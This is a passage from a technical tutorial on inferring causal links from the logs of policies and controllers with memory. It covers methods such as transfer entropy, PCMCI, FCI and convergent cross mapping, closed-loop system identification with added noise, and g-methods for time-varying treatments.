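This split has a causal meaning if nothing outside the log affects both sequences. Tsur and colleagues present a result by Raginsky that compares the distribution of actions when a sequence of observations is seen with the distribution when the same sequence is set from outside. Averaged over runs, the gap between the two equals the information that flows from actions to observations.

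Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to pull a drawer, and the drawer is open afterwards if and only if the robot pulled it. Given an open drawer in the log, the probability that the robot pulled it is 1. If an experimenter sets the drawer's position instead, an open drawer is no evidence about the pull, which still has probability ½. The log ratio of these probabilities is log2(1 / ½) = 1 bit, which equals the information that the pull transmits to the next camera image. Without feedback from the pull to the image, the probability of a pull would be the same whether the drawer was observed open or set open.

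The idea goes back to Hans Marko, who applied a similar measure to the actions of two interacting monkeys. He called the pattern "dictator" behaviour when one animal's actions were less predictable and transmitted more information to the other. This asymmetry shows whose actions are more useful for prediction, but observation alone cannot always identify a leader (see "Intervening on the environment and on the policy's memory").

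### Searching for a graph over lagged variables

Constraint-based methods test which variables are independent of each other once others are held fixed, and keep the graphs that fit the results. Independence alone often doesn't determine the direction of influence. For example, a chain from smoking through tar in the lungs to cancer implies the same independences as the chain in reverse (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023, *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*). With time series, the analyst can rule out any arrow that runs backwards in time.

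PCMCI is a widely used method of this type for time series. It works in two stages:

1. For each variable at time t, list every variable at lags 1 to L as a possible cause. Remove those that become independent of the target when stronger candidates are held fixed.
2. Test each possible link again, this time holding fixed the other selected causes of the target and also the selected causes of the source.

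The second stage keeps the link from X at lag τ to Y unless this independence holds:

```
X_(t−τ)  independent of  Y_t,  given  causes(Y_t) without X_(t−τ)  and  causes(X_(t−τ))
```

Holding the source's own causes fixed reduces false links between variables that merely change slowly. In the temperature example, the test of w_t → m_(t+1) holds m_t and w_(t−1) fixed, which leaves only the latest random change in the temperature, with variance 1. The information is then ½ log2(1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.16 bits, about half the transfer entropy. This figure would stay the same if the temperature changed more slowly. It helps decide whether an arrow exists, but it understates how much ordinary temperature changes affect the memory.

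The basic version assumes faithfulness, no unlogged common causes, no influence within a row and no influence beyond lag L. Later variants relax some of these assumptions. A long memory makes L hard to choose. Ten variables with 50 lags give 5,000 possible links to test, and testing more lags leads to more false alarms or missed links.

A memory without noise also violates faithfulness. If m_t is an exact function of the logged observations, it does not vary when they are held fixed, so no test can then detect its influence on the action. The search may therefore draw arrows directly from old observations to the action. The resulting graph can correctly describe the policy's overall behaviour, but it is wrong about what would happen if someone edited the memory.

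Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is a constraint-based algorithm that allows for unlogged common causes. It returns a graph in which some ends of edges stay undetermined. Its designers intended it for systems without cycles, but Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, proved that its output is also correct for certain systems with feedback. Their proof has three main conditions:

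- The system's equations are "simple", meaning that any subset of them has exactly one solution for its own variables, given the rest.
- All independences in the data follow from the graph, by a rule adapted to cycles. This is a version of faithfulness.
- Nobody has selected the data by an effect of the variables. A database that contains only crashes fails this condition, because crashing is a collider.

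FCI can handle hundreds or even thousands of variables if each has few connections, whereas an earlier method for the same class of systems could handle only about five to seven. But it can establish very little inside a loop. The proof replaces each group of variables that all affect one another with an acyclic group in which every pair is connected, and any ordering of that group fits the same independences. If traffic density, camera image, memory and braking form one loop, FCI therefore cannot determine the direction of any edge among them.

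FCI also cannot determine where an outside influence enters. If rain affects only the camera image, the replacement graph still connects rain to all four variables. If there is a second, independent outside influence, such as roadworks, FCI can rule out that the loop affects either influence. This may help find disturbances, but explaining the braking still requires a log with one row per step.

### Convergent cross mapping

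Convergent cross mapping tries to reconstruct the cause from the effect. If the environment drives a memory, the memory's history should contain information about the environment. To test whether w affects m:

1. Describe each moment by several successive values of m, such as m_t, m_(t−1) and m_(t−2).
2. For each moment, find the other moments with the most similar descriptions.
3. Average w over those moments, with more weight on closer matches, to estimate w_t.
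4. Correlate the estimates with the real values of w, and repeat with longer stretches of the log. If the correlation rises and then levels off, infer that w affects m.

Takens' theorem justifies the method. In a deterministic system, enough successive values of one variable are usually sufficient to reconstruct the state of the whole system. The method therefore needs a system that is close to deterministic and often returns to similar states. It is poorly suited to a language-model agent that draws its actions at random and rarely encounters the same situation twice.

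This method also fails when the memory closely tracks the environment. If each value of the memory corresponds to one value of the environment, either can be used to reconstruct the other, and both directions pass the test even when influence runs only one way. Physicists call such variables synchronised. In a closed loop both directions should pass anyway, but the result does not indicate how much of the influence on an action came through memory.

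Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, compared four established methods on 17 physical, ecological and mathematical systems. If results with reservations count as passes, the methods found links consistent with the system this often:

| Method | Consistent results out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy (conditional) | 14 |
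| PCMCI | 10 |
| Convergent cross mapping | 6 |
| Granger causality (conditional) | 5 |

The researchers were promoting their own method, which passed all 17, and another choice of systems could change the order. The shared failures are more informative. All four methods failed when three variables were synchronised, and again when two causes carried the same information about an effect. The stored image and the open drawer in the drawer search can be such a pair. Once either is known, the other adds nothing to the prediction, so a conditional test can rule out both as causes.

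The new method, SURD, divides the information about a variable's next value into parts that are unique to one variable, shared by several, or available only from several together. It also reports a "leak", the part that no logged variable explains. For the drawer search, it could report that the image and the drawer carry shared information, which is better than dismissing both, but it could not establish which one the policy used. A large leak might indicate unlogged memory, but a policy that picks actions at random would also produce one.

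### Unlogged memory

Suppose a robot tosses a coin at each junction to choose left or right, stores the choice, flashes a light on that side and turns one step later. The light has no effect on the turn, since the robot would turn exactly as before if someone cut the wire to the light. But if the log contains only the light and the turn, the transfer entropy is 1 bit per junction from light to turn and 0 in the opposite direction, so every method that relies on time order will infer that the light influences the turn. The stored choice causes both, and once the analyst adds it to the log, the light no longer improves predictions of the turn.

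A similar problem arises when a language-model agent writes "I will open the file" and then opens it. The earlier context could have caused both the sentence and the action. The sentence also enters the context window, so it may itself affect the action, but we can't infer the size of that effect from how well the sentence predicts the action.

Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*, tested this type of error by intervention. They simulated three interacting variables and calculated transfer entropy from only two, X and Y, treating the third as unobserved. The result suggested a lasting one-way influence from X to Y. When they set X from outside, its effect on Y disappeared much sooner than the transfer entropy implied. Setting the unobserved variable had a long-lasting effect on both X and Y.

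They also found that slow variables tend to look like sources of information. In another simulation, X and Y had the same role in the forces between them, but X moved more slowly, and at longer delays information appeared to flow only from X to Y. A memory state often changes more slowly than the observations that feed it, so an analyst who sees a strong flow from memory to observations should check whether the difference in speed could explain it.

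Feedback can also make an indirect influence look stronger than a direct one. Das and ten Wolde simulated a system in which X and Y affect each other and Y affects Z, so X affects Z only through Y. When the feedback from Y to X was about as strong as the influence of X on Y, the transfer entropy from X to Z exceeded that from X to Y. If Y is a policy's memory, an analyst who ranks links by transfer entropy could wrongly infer that X affects Z without going through the memory.

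Leaving a policy's memory unrecorded does not always harm the analysis. If the memory depends only on logged observations, logged actions and the policy's own noise, the full history of observations and actions is enough to determine how the policy would respond to a given sequence of observations. Unrecorded memory causes problems when the analysis uses only a few lags, when it compares two outputs of the same policy, or when the memory contains information about the environment from before the log began.

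### Anticipation

A car that has driven a route before can brake before a bend comes into view. The braking then precedes the bend in the log and helps predict it, so it appears to cause the bend. If a road has n segments, each independently straight or curved with equal probability, and the car brakes in a segment exactly when the next one is curved, the directed information is n − 1 bits from braking to bends and 0 from bends to braking.

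Tsur and colleagues use sequences with this structure, though not the car example, to show how directed information differs from mutual information. They describe information as flowing from the sequence that is ahead to the one that follows, which is correct as a statement about prediction. In the car example, the causal explanation is that the layout of the road determined both the bend and, through earlier trips, the content of the memory.

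An intervention would expose the error. Forcing the car to brake does not create a bend in the road, and if the log has one row per second instead of one per segment, extra braking makes the bend arrive later. If the analyst adds the memory to the log, braking no longer improves the prediction of the bend, but the memory still predicts it, so the false arrow now starts at the memory. To remove the false arrow, the analyst has to add the map, or at least the record of earlier trips.

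Any policy that plans or has learned a regular pattern can act before an event it predicts, and an analyst can then mistake the action for the event's cause. For example, a thermostat that starts heating at six because people arrive at seven would appear to cause their arrival. Where the environment follows a schedule or has a fixed layout, the analyst should include the schedule or layout in every model before testing whether actions affect later events.

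### Sampling slower than the loop

A cause and its effect can end up in the same row of a log, as in the car log with one row per minute. Their order also becomes harder to detect when a log skips steps, as in the temperature example. With every step logged, one extra degree raises the next memory value by 0.5. With only every 50th step logged, it raises the next logged value by 0.006, which is too small to detect in most logs. Temperature and memory in the same row are still strongly correlated (0.77), but this correlation has no time order, so the analyst can't tell from it which one influences the other.

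Averaging can even make one variable appear to influence another when it doesn't. Suppose each row holds the average of two steps, and the analyst predicts the next average temperature from the latest averages of temperature and memory. The coefficient on the memory is about −0.11, although the memory has no effect on the temperature, because the memory responds to the temperature with a delay. For a given average temperature, a high memory value suggests that the warmer step came first and that the temperature is therefore already falling.

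With enough data, this coefficient would pass a significance test, and the analyst would report feedback in a system that has none. Some variants of PCMCI allow for influence within a row, but they cannot restore the order of events that averaging has removed. A log with one row per pass keeps that order if it also records whether the policy read each value before or after acting.

### Assumptions and failures by method

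| Method | Main assumptions | What breaks it for a policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | Linear relations, stable statistics, all common causes logged | A memory that tracks the environment closely; delays longer than the chosen lags |
| Transfer entropy | All common causes logged, enough data for the history length | Long memory, which needs too much data; shortcuts that truncate the history |
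| Directed information | As for transfer entropy, and a known order within each step | Memory of a route or schedule from before the log began |
| PCMCI | Faithfulness, a maximum lag, all common causes logged (in the basic version) | A memory that is an exact function of logged observations; an unlogged memory that drives two outputs |
| FCI with cycles | Simple equations, faithfulness adapted to cycles, no selection of cases | Variables on the same loop, whose order it cannot determine; logs that contain only failures |
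| Convergent cross mapping | Nearly deterministic system that revisits similar states | Random actions; memory and environment that are synchronised |

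## Why a good controller hides its own causal links, and how added noise reveals them

Most of the methods in the table above need a cause and its effect to vary together. A controller, which is a policy that tries to keep some quantity near a target, weakens this correlation. If a thermostat works well, the room's temperature hardly varies, so it correlates with neither the weather nor the heating, although both affect it.

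*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the usual defence of faithfulness, that an exact cancellation, like the one between the two routes in the earlier heating example, would be an unlikely coincidence. Coefficients picked at random would almost never cancel, and a small change to one of them would restore the correlation. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) argues that this defence fails for controllers, because a controller keeps producing the cancellation when the coefficients change.

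### An integrating controller

Kennaway's first example has two equations:

```
rate of change of O = 100 × (R − P)     controller
P = O + D                               environment
```

P is the controlled variable, R is its target (here 0), O is the controller's output, and D is the disturbance, which stands for everything else that affects P. The output is a running total of past errors, so this is a very simple policy with memory. In the simulation, the disturbance varied smoothly over about a second, and the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to settle. A run of 1,000 seconds gave these correlations:

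| Pair | Causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Direct | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | Only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

The controller senses only P, not the disturbance. But an analyst who drew causal arrows based on the strong correlations would connect the disturbance to the output and leave out the controlled variable.

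The near-zero in the first row follows from the controller's equation. With the target at 0, P is always −1/100 of the rate at which O changes. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because it rises through each level as often as it falls through it. The other two correlations can then be derived from P = O + D:

```
corr(P, D) = sd(P) / sd(D)
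corr(O, D) = −√( 1 − var(P) / var(D) )
```

The disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable, which gives 0.043 and −0.999, as in the simulation.

More data does not help with the first row. The true correlation is zero for any gain, so a longer run only brings the estimate closer to zero. Sampling more often doesn't help either, since a smooth signal adds little new information from one millisecond to the next. Two unrelated disturbances of this kind had chance correlations with a standard deviation of 0.023 over a full run, so Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. That cutoff is too pessimistic for the second row, where the formula gives a true value above zero. A long enough run would distinguish it from zero, although the value shrinks as the controller improves.

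Measuring most of the disturbance helps little. In another simulation, the log included 90% of the disturbance's variance. The controlled variable, P, equals the output plus the full disturbance, but the output plus the measured part correlated with P at only 0.132. The correlation was low because the unmeasured part was still about seven times as large as the variation remaining in P.

### Assumptions that can be weakened without rescue

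Kennaway went through several methods that relax the standard assumptions and found that none of them recovers the real graph:

- **Allowing cycles.** One method for cyclic graphs requires that the distribution of each variable given its direct causes should determine the joint distribution of all of them. In the example above it doesn't, because any correlation between output and disturbance would fit.
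- **Weakening faithfulness.** A milder condition, triangle faithfulness, demands non-zero correlations only among variables that are all directly connected. When the target varied as well as the disturbance, six of the twelve correlations it demands were zero.
- **Disturbing the system before it settles.** With disturbances ten times faster than the controller, the correlation between output and controlled variable was still zero.

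The data from each of these systems are faithful to a graph other than the real one, so a test for faithfulness would not detect the problem.

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) studies variables that react to a lasting change and then return to their old value. It confirms that the usual reading of causal discovery results can mislead once such a system has settled, but gives conditions under which an analyst can detect this behaviour in data.

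The sampling rate matters more than any of these assumptions. With one row per millisecond, each change in the output O equals −0.1 times the controlled variable P, so regressing the change in O on P recovers the controller's rule exactly. If the rows are more than a second apart, hardly any trace of the rule remains. A log of every pass through the loop therefore reveals more about the arrow into the controller than Kennaway's correlations suggest. The arrow from the output back to the controlled variable is still hard to measure because the log doesn't include the disturbance.

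### How far this applies to learned policies

Kennaway describes these results as theoretical, and all the examples are simple linear controllers. Learned policies differ from them in at least three ways.

They control less well. If an integrating controller only halves the variation in P, the formulas above give correlations of 0.5 between disturbance and controlled variable and −0.87 between disturbance and output. Both links would appear in an ordinary log, but the correlation between output and controlled variable would still be zero.

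A recurrent network could learn to act on the current error, on a running total of the error, or on a mixture of the two, and an analyst can't assume one without checking. If a policy acts in proportion to the current error and its target is fixed, what it does correlates perfectly with what it senses. In Kennaway's example, the controller acts on the running total, which hides this link.

Finally, many learned policies have goals other than holding something steady. The robot in the drawer search is looking for keys, and no disturbance pushes the keys away from a target. But larger tasks often include some control, such as keeping a grip firm or a car in its lane. Something similar can happen with software agents. If a coding agent works until all the tests pass, the number of bugs at the start will correlate strongly with the number of edits, but neither will correlate with the final test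 result, even though both bugs and edits affect the tests.

### Two environments with the same log

Control causes a further problem even in a log with every step and no sensor noise. Control engineers write y for the measured quantity and u for the action. Let y be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target, and consider two possible environments under the same policy:

```
Environment A     y_(t+1) = 0.9 y_t + 0.5 u_t + noise
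Environment B     y_(t+1) = 0.4 y_t + noise
Policy            u_t = −y_t
```

In environment B, the actions do nothing. In environment A, substituting −y_t for u_t gives 0.9 y_t − 0.5 y_t = 0.4 y_t, so both environments produce the same log. If the coefficients are a on y_t and b on u_t, every pair with a − b = 0.4 fits this log equally well. One such pair is a = 0 and b = −0.4, which would mean that heating cools the room.

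The difference matters once someone changes the policy. If the room is one degree too warm and the policy is switched off, the expected excess after five steps is 0.59 degrees in environment A and 0.01 in environment B. No analysis of the log can determine which prediction is correct. In both environments, a Granger test would correctly find that the actions don't improve predictions of y made from its own past.

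Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, point out that knowing the controller's rule does not remove this ambiguity. The analyst needs to know part of the environment instead. For example, if the analyst has learned from a night with the heating off that a = 0.9, then b must be 0.5.

Now add a small random term r_t to each action, independent of everything that came before, so that u_t = −y_t + r_t:

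```
Environment A     y_(t+1) = 0.4 y_t + 0.5 r_t + noise
Environment B     y_(t+1) = 0.4 y_t + noise
```

The random term affects the next temperature only in environment A. Because of this term, u_t is no longer an exact multiple of y_t, so a regression of y_(t+1) on y_t and u_t now has a unique answer. Engineers call such a term excitation.

Changing the policy's rule partway through a run also reveals the causal links. Suppose the policy uses u_t = −y_t for the first half and u_t = −0.5 y_t for the second. The two halves give a − b = 0.4 and a − 0.5b = 0.65, and the only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Pelckmans (2010) proves in *System Identification, Lecture 8* that any two different settings are enough for a system of this form. With several actions and sensors, Gustavsson and colleagues show that the analyst needs at least 1 + (number of actions / number of sensors) settings, or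 four for a machine with six motors and two sensors. Zhu, Yan and Zhu apply the idea to controllers that plan ahead with a model. They switch the penalty that the controller assigns to its inputs, so they need no test signals. For a learned policy, two checkpoints saved at different points in training could serve as the two settings, provided they respond differently to the same situation.

### The direct, indirect and joint methods

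Engineers estimate an environment from closed-loop data in three main ways, and all three give the right answer in the example above once the action includes a random term.

The **direct** method fits a model from actions and observations to the next observation, as though there were no feedback. In the example, this is the regression of y_(t+1) on y_t and u_t. The method requires no knowledge of the policy, however complicated it is. *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) notes that the policy may even change over time. But the method does require a good model of the noise. If a cold draught lasts for several steps, the policy heats the room because it has cooled, but the draught keeps the room cool. A model that treats the noise at each step as independent will then underestimate the effect of heating.

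Enqvist compares three models in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, using 10,000 samples from a simulated loop. A model with the right form for the environment but too simple a form for the noise gave a biased estimate. A model with the right form for both was accurate. The third model used 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs, which let it imitate almost any linear noise, and it was also accurate to a good approximation. According to *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks*, the direct method also goes wrong if the sensors are noisy or if disturbances at different points of the loop are correlated.

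The **indirect** method uses the random term, the observations and the policy's exact rule. The analyst first estimates how y responds to r and gets coefficients of 0.4 on y_t and 0.5 on r_t. The coefficient on r_t is b. Since the policy subtracts y_t from the action, a is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. An error in the rule causes an error in the result, so an analyst who believed that the policy's gain was 0.8 instead of 1 would get a = 0.8. Enqvist lists limits on the actuator as one source of such errors. This method suits neural networks badly because they rarely have a simple linear rule.

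The **joint** method treats both actions and observations as responses to the random term. In the example, one unit of r_t raises u_t by 1 and y_(t+1) by 0.5, and dividing the second effect by the first gives b. The analyst doesn't need to know the policy's rule or model the noise in detail, but the estimate is usually less precise than the direct method's. Some versions work without a recorded random term, but for these Anderson and Gevers assume that the controller is linear, does not change over time and has its own noise. For a learned policy, it is safer to record the random term.

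### Why a naive spectral estimate can return the controller

Spectral analysis estimates how strongly an output responds to slow and fast variations in an input. The usual estimate divides the joint variation of input and output at each frequency by the variation of the input. This works when nothing feeds back from output to input. In a closed loop with u = −F y + r, it tends instead towards

```
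( G Φ_r − F* Φ_v ) / ( Φ_r + |F|² Φ_v )
```

where G is the environment's true response, F is the controller's gain, F* is its complex conjugate, and Φ_r and Φ_v are the strengths of the added signal and the noise at that frequency. Without an added signal, Φ_r is 0 and the expression reduces to −1/F, the negative inverse of the controller. The reason is simple. If every action is −F times the observation, then every observation is −1/F times the action, and the log contains no other relation between them.

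In the heating example, F is 1, so the estimate is −1 at every frequency. This would mean that one unit of steady heating makes the room a degree colder, but in environment A the same heating makes the room 5 degrees warmer, since 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

Adding noise does not repair this estimate unless the noise is very large. Suppose the random term has the same standard deviation as the room's own noise, 1. For slow variations, Φ_v is 100, because each shock fades by only a tenth per step and its effects add up to ten times its size. The estimate is then (5 − 100) / (1 + 100) = −0.94, which still reflects the controller almost entirely. The joint method divides the response of y to r by the response of u to r, which cancels the effect of the feedback.

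### Controllers that need no added noise

A policy with memory can sometimes make its environment identifiable without added noise or changes of setting. Suppose the policy also responds to the previous reading:

```
u_t = −0.6 y_t − 0.4 y_(t−1)
```

In environment A, the result is y_(t+1) = 0.6 y_t − 0.2 y_(t−1) + noise. The environment itself does not use y_(t−1), so that term must come through the action. Therefore 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5, and the coefficient on y_t then gives a = 0.9.

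A delay has the same effect. If the policy is again u_t = −y_t but its actions take an extra step to reach the room, then y_(t+1) = 0.9 y_t − 0.5 y_(t−1) + noise, and the analyst can read a and b from the coefficients.

Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived exact conditions for a linear controller with no noise of its own. For the simplest common class of models, Shardt and Huang, in *Conditions for Identifiability Using Routine Operating Data for a First-Order ARX Process*, quote the requirement in this form:

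```
max( n_x − n_a , n_y − n_b )  ≥  0
```

Here n_a and n_b are the numbers of past outputs and past actions in the model of the environment. The controller uses observations up to n_x steps back and its own actions up to n_y steps back. Roughly, the controller needs at least as much memory as the environment. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković prove a version for several inputs and outputs in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*. If the controller is complex enough and the run is long enough, the environment's noise alone allows a unique estimate of the model to any precision.

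The result assumes that the room doesn't respond directly to y_(t−1), which the analyst can't test from the log. Without that assumption, an environment with coefficients 0.6 and −0.2 in which actions do nothing fits the first example perfectly. Gustavsson and colleagues make the same point about linear feedback in general. The analyst must know in advance how far back the environment's own dynamics reach, and can't learn this from a longer log.

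Counting terms can also overstate a controller's memory. The rule u_t = 0.5 u_(t−1) − y_t + 0.5 y_(t−1) appears to use two past values, but a policy that has always acted as u_t = −y_t also satisfies it. Cancellation can also make the estimates useless even when the controller passes the formal test. Shardt and Huang simulated a loop that met the condition on the number of terms, but the estimates became effectively infinite when one parameter of the environment was −13/18, and they were biased near that value.

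### Choosing the size of the perturbation

Even where the policy's memory would be enough, added noise gives an answer sooner. For environment A with room noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of b is about 1 / (sd(r) × √N) after N steps. The cost is extra variation in the temperature:

| Standard deviation of r | Increase in the variance of y | Steps for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
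| 0.1 | 0.25% | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 400 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 100 |

Doubling the noise cuts the required run length to a quarter, so the experimenter can start from the largest safe variation and work back to the size of r.

Keeping the feedback on during the experiment can be better than switching it off. Gustavsson and colleagues found that, in a first-order system with a limit on the variance of the output, the most informative experiment combined the tightest possible control with added white noise. Except in one special case, no experiment without feedback could match it. Suppose the variance of y must stay below 1.25. Without control it would be 5.26, so the feedback must stay on. The policy u_t = −y_t allows added noise with variance 0.2. The tighter policy u_t = −1.8 y_t removes all predictable variation and allows noise with variance 1, so the experiment needs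 only a fifth as many steps.

Not every input needs its own noise. Bazanella and colleagues simulated a system with two inputs and two outputs and varied only one of the two targets. Across 500 experiments of 1,000 steps each, the total variance of the estimates was 1.047, close to the planned limit of 1.

The experimenter should add the noise after the policy has chosen its action and record the noise separately. If the policy stores its actions, it also matters whether it stores the command or the action that took place, as in the first section's discussion of overridden actions. The noise should change quickly, because a policy has time to counteract a slow push, which then reveals less about what the action does by itself. In environment A, a constant extra unit of heating eventually raises the temperature by 0.83 degrees when the policy is running and by 5 degrees when it is not.

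### The test for the controlled variable

The same resistance can serve as evidence. Kennaway recommends a procedure from the work of William Powers, the test for the controlled variable, which looks for an effect that ought to occur and doesn't:

1. Guess which quantity the policy might be holding steady.
2. Find a disturbance that should move this quantity by a known physical mechanism, and work out how far it would move without control.
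3. Apply the disturbance gently enough for the policy to cope with it.
4. If the quantity moves much less than expected, look for an action that changes in the opposite direction.

Suppose a crosswind would be expected to push a self-driving car half a metre sideways, but the car moves only 3 centimetres and the steering turns into the wind. The car is probably controlling its position in the lane. To find out which position it is holding, an experimenter could repaint the left line 20 centimetres further left on a test track. If the car moves 10 centimetres left, it is keeping to the middle of the lane. If it moves 20, it is keeping its distance from the left line. If it does not move, it may be following the right line or a map.

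If a quantity doesn't move when disturbed, that alone is weak evidence of control, because the quantity may simply be hard to move. A nail resists a push without anything else changing to oppose it, whereas a controller acts against the disturbance. Briefly blocking that action, where this is safe, gives a further check, because the disturbance should then have its full effect.

### When the policy cancels the intervention

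Resistance also affects experiments that are not meant to find a controlled variable. If an experimenter attempts do(X = x) on a quantity X that a policy controls, the policy's actions still affect X and push it back. Kennaway points out that a force strong enough to hold X in place may drive the policy into a state that never occurs in normal operation, while a weaker force is only one more disturbance.

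In Kennaway's example, a candle near a thermostat causes it to turn down the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who did not know about the thermostat might conclude that candles cool rooms, or that the furnace can sense candles.

Three signs suggest that a policy has counteracted an intervention: the variable returns to its earlier value while the intervention continues, an action shifts by a similar amount in the opposite direction, or the main effect appears somewhere the experimenter did not intervene. The result is still a valid total effect of adding the disturbance, but it is not the effect of setting the variable. To estimate the effect of setting the variable, the experimenter has to measure the response before the policy reacts or hold the policy's actions fixed.

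### What linear theory leaves out

Neural policies are nonlinear, which gives them one advantage over the controllers in these proofs. Shardt and Huang note that a markedly nonlinear controller can make a linear environment identifiable, because its actions are no longer a fixed multiple of its observations. But this helps only if the environment is linear. If the next state could be any function of the present state and the action, and the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the log shows the effect of only that action there, however nonlinear the policy is. This is a failure of positivity, which the next section covers.

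Small noise also reveals only the effects of actions close to the usual one. In a linear system, that is enough to predict the effect of any action. But a robot whose hand is nudged by a millimetre still opens the same drawer, so even a thousand such nudges give no information about what would have happened if it had gone to a different cabinet.

The conditions on memory do not carry over either, because they depend on the number of past terms in a linear formula, and a recurrent network has no such number. Its effective memory can differ between situations, and near a steady target the network may behave almost exactly like u_t = −y_t. A network may also respond to the noise itself. If jerky movements were rare in training, the perturbed runs may show behaviour that ordinary runs do not.

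For language-model agents, it isn't clear what a small perturbation would be, because changing one word of a command can change everything the command does. But these agents commonly draw their actions at random, so their logs may already contain the independent variation that engineers otherwise have to add. To use it, the analyst needs the probability of each action at the time the agent took it, and has to count different wordings of the same command as one action. If the agent almost always does the same thing, the experimenter can occasionally replace a whole action with a randomly chosen alternative and record the probability of doing so.

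## Estimating the effect of past actions that changed the conditions for later ones

Random variation in a policy's actions lets an analyst estimate the effect of a single action. The joint effect of several successive actions is harder to estimate, because each action can change the conditions that prompt the next. As explained in the first section, an environment state can then be a mediator, a confounder and a collider at once, so the analyst can't find the joint effect either by holding the state fixed or by ignoring it. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls this problem treatment-confounder feedback, a term that reflects its first thorough study in medicine.

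James Robins, who trained as a doctor, began working on this problem in 1982. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014), one prompt was a paper on factory workers. Sick workers tend to leave their jobs, so those with the longest exposure to a hazard can look the healthiest. Another prompt was his own experience of changing a patient's treatment as test results came in. Robins proved that the standard analysis of the time could show an effect of exposure when there was none, even if every relevant variable was measured.

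HIV treatment is the usual example. McGrath, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe in *gfoRmula* how the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, predicts both later treatment and death, while earlier treatment changes the count. The doctor corresponds to a policy with memory, and the patient's body is the environment.

### A warning light that misleads in two ways

Suppose an agent looks after a machine that has a hidden fault (U) in half of all runs. In half of the runs, chosen by coin toss, the agent starts with a self-test (A0), which always turns on a warning light (L). Without a self-test, the light comes on only if the fault is present. The agent then shuts the machine down (A1) with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. The shutdown comes too late to help, so the machine crashes (Y) exactly when it has the fault, and neither action makes any difference. A thousand typical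 runs look like this:

| Self-test | Fault and crash | Light | Shut down | Kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On | 200 | 50 |
| Yes | No | On | 200 | 50 |
| No | Yes | On | 200 | 50 |
| No | No | Off | 50 | 200 |

The log does not show the fault until the machine crashes. An analyst who simply compares runs finds a crash in 400 of the 650 runs with a shutdown (62%) and in 100 of the 350 without one (29%). Shutting down seems to double the risk because the light that prompts shutdowns is also a sign of the fault.

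Comparing only runs in which the light was in the same state fixes the problem for the shutdown. With the light on, the machine crashed in 67% of runs whether or not the agent shut it down, and with the light off it never crashed.

Applying the same remedy to the self-test creates an error. If the analyst ignores the light, the crash rate is correctly estimated at 50% with and without the self-test. But among runs with the light on, the machine crashed in all 250 without a self-test and in only 250 of the 500 with one, so the self-test seems to cut crashes from 100% to 50%. This happens because the light is a collider. Without a self-test it comes on only when there is a fault, but after a self-test it gives no information about whether there is one.

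The analyst therefore has to adjust for the light when estimating the effect of the shutdown, but not when estimating the effect of the self-test. A single regression of crashes on both actions can't estimate both effects correctly. Even though the self-test was decided by a coin toss, adjusting for the light biases the estimate of its effect, because the light came after the self-test.

Al Tawil, McGrath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* that adjusting for a condition that an earlier action changed can remove part of that action's effect, as with the open drawer in the first section. For example, if a drug saves lives by raising the CD4 count, comparing only patients with equal counts hides that benefit.

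### Three methods that give the right answer

Robins developed three methods for this problem, known together as g-methods. The **g-formula** averages over the states of the light, but gives each state the probability it has after the first action in question:

```
P( Y | do(a0, a1) )  =  Σ_l  P( Y | a0, l, a1 ) × P( l | a0 )

No self-test:   1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5  =  0.5
Self-test:      0.5 × 1            =  0.5
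```

The result is 50% for all four sequences of actions, since the crash rates on the right are the same whether or not the agent shuts down. Ordinary adjustment would replace P(l | a0) with P(l), the overall frequency of each state. Here it would give no estimate for the self-test, because it requires the crash rate with the light off after a self-test, and the light is never off after a self-test.

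With more steps, the formula multiplies one such probability per step, each depending on the whole history so far. The sum soon becomes too long to calculate directly, so McGrath and colleagues' software estimates it by simulation. The software uses the log to fit models of how the state responds to past states and actions. It then uses these models as a simulator of the environment, generating artificial histories in which the chosen actions replace the recorded ones.

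**Inverse probability weighting** needs no model of the environment. It weights each run by 1 divided by the probability that the policy would take the actions in that run. The policy makes each self-test choice with probability 0.5 and, when the light is on, shuts the machine down with probability 0.8. A run with the light on and a shutdown therefore has weight 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. If the agent kept the machine running with the light on, the weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10.

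| Actions | Crashes × weight | Other runs × weight | Weighted crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test, shutdown | 200 × 2.5 = 500 | 200 × 2.5 = 500 | 50% |
| Self-test, no shutdown | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50% |
| No self-test, shutdown | 200 × 2.5 = 500 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50% |
| No self-test, no shutdown | 50 × 10 = 500 | 200 × 2.5 = 500 | 50% |

The weighted runs resemble an experiment in which the agent ignored the light, so simple comparisons between them are valid.

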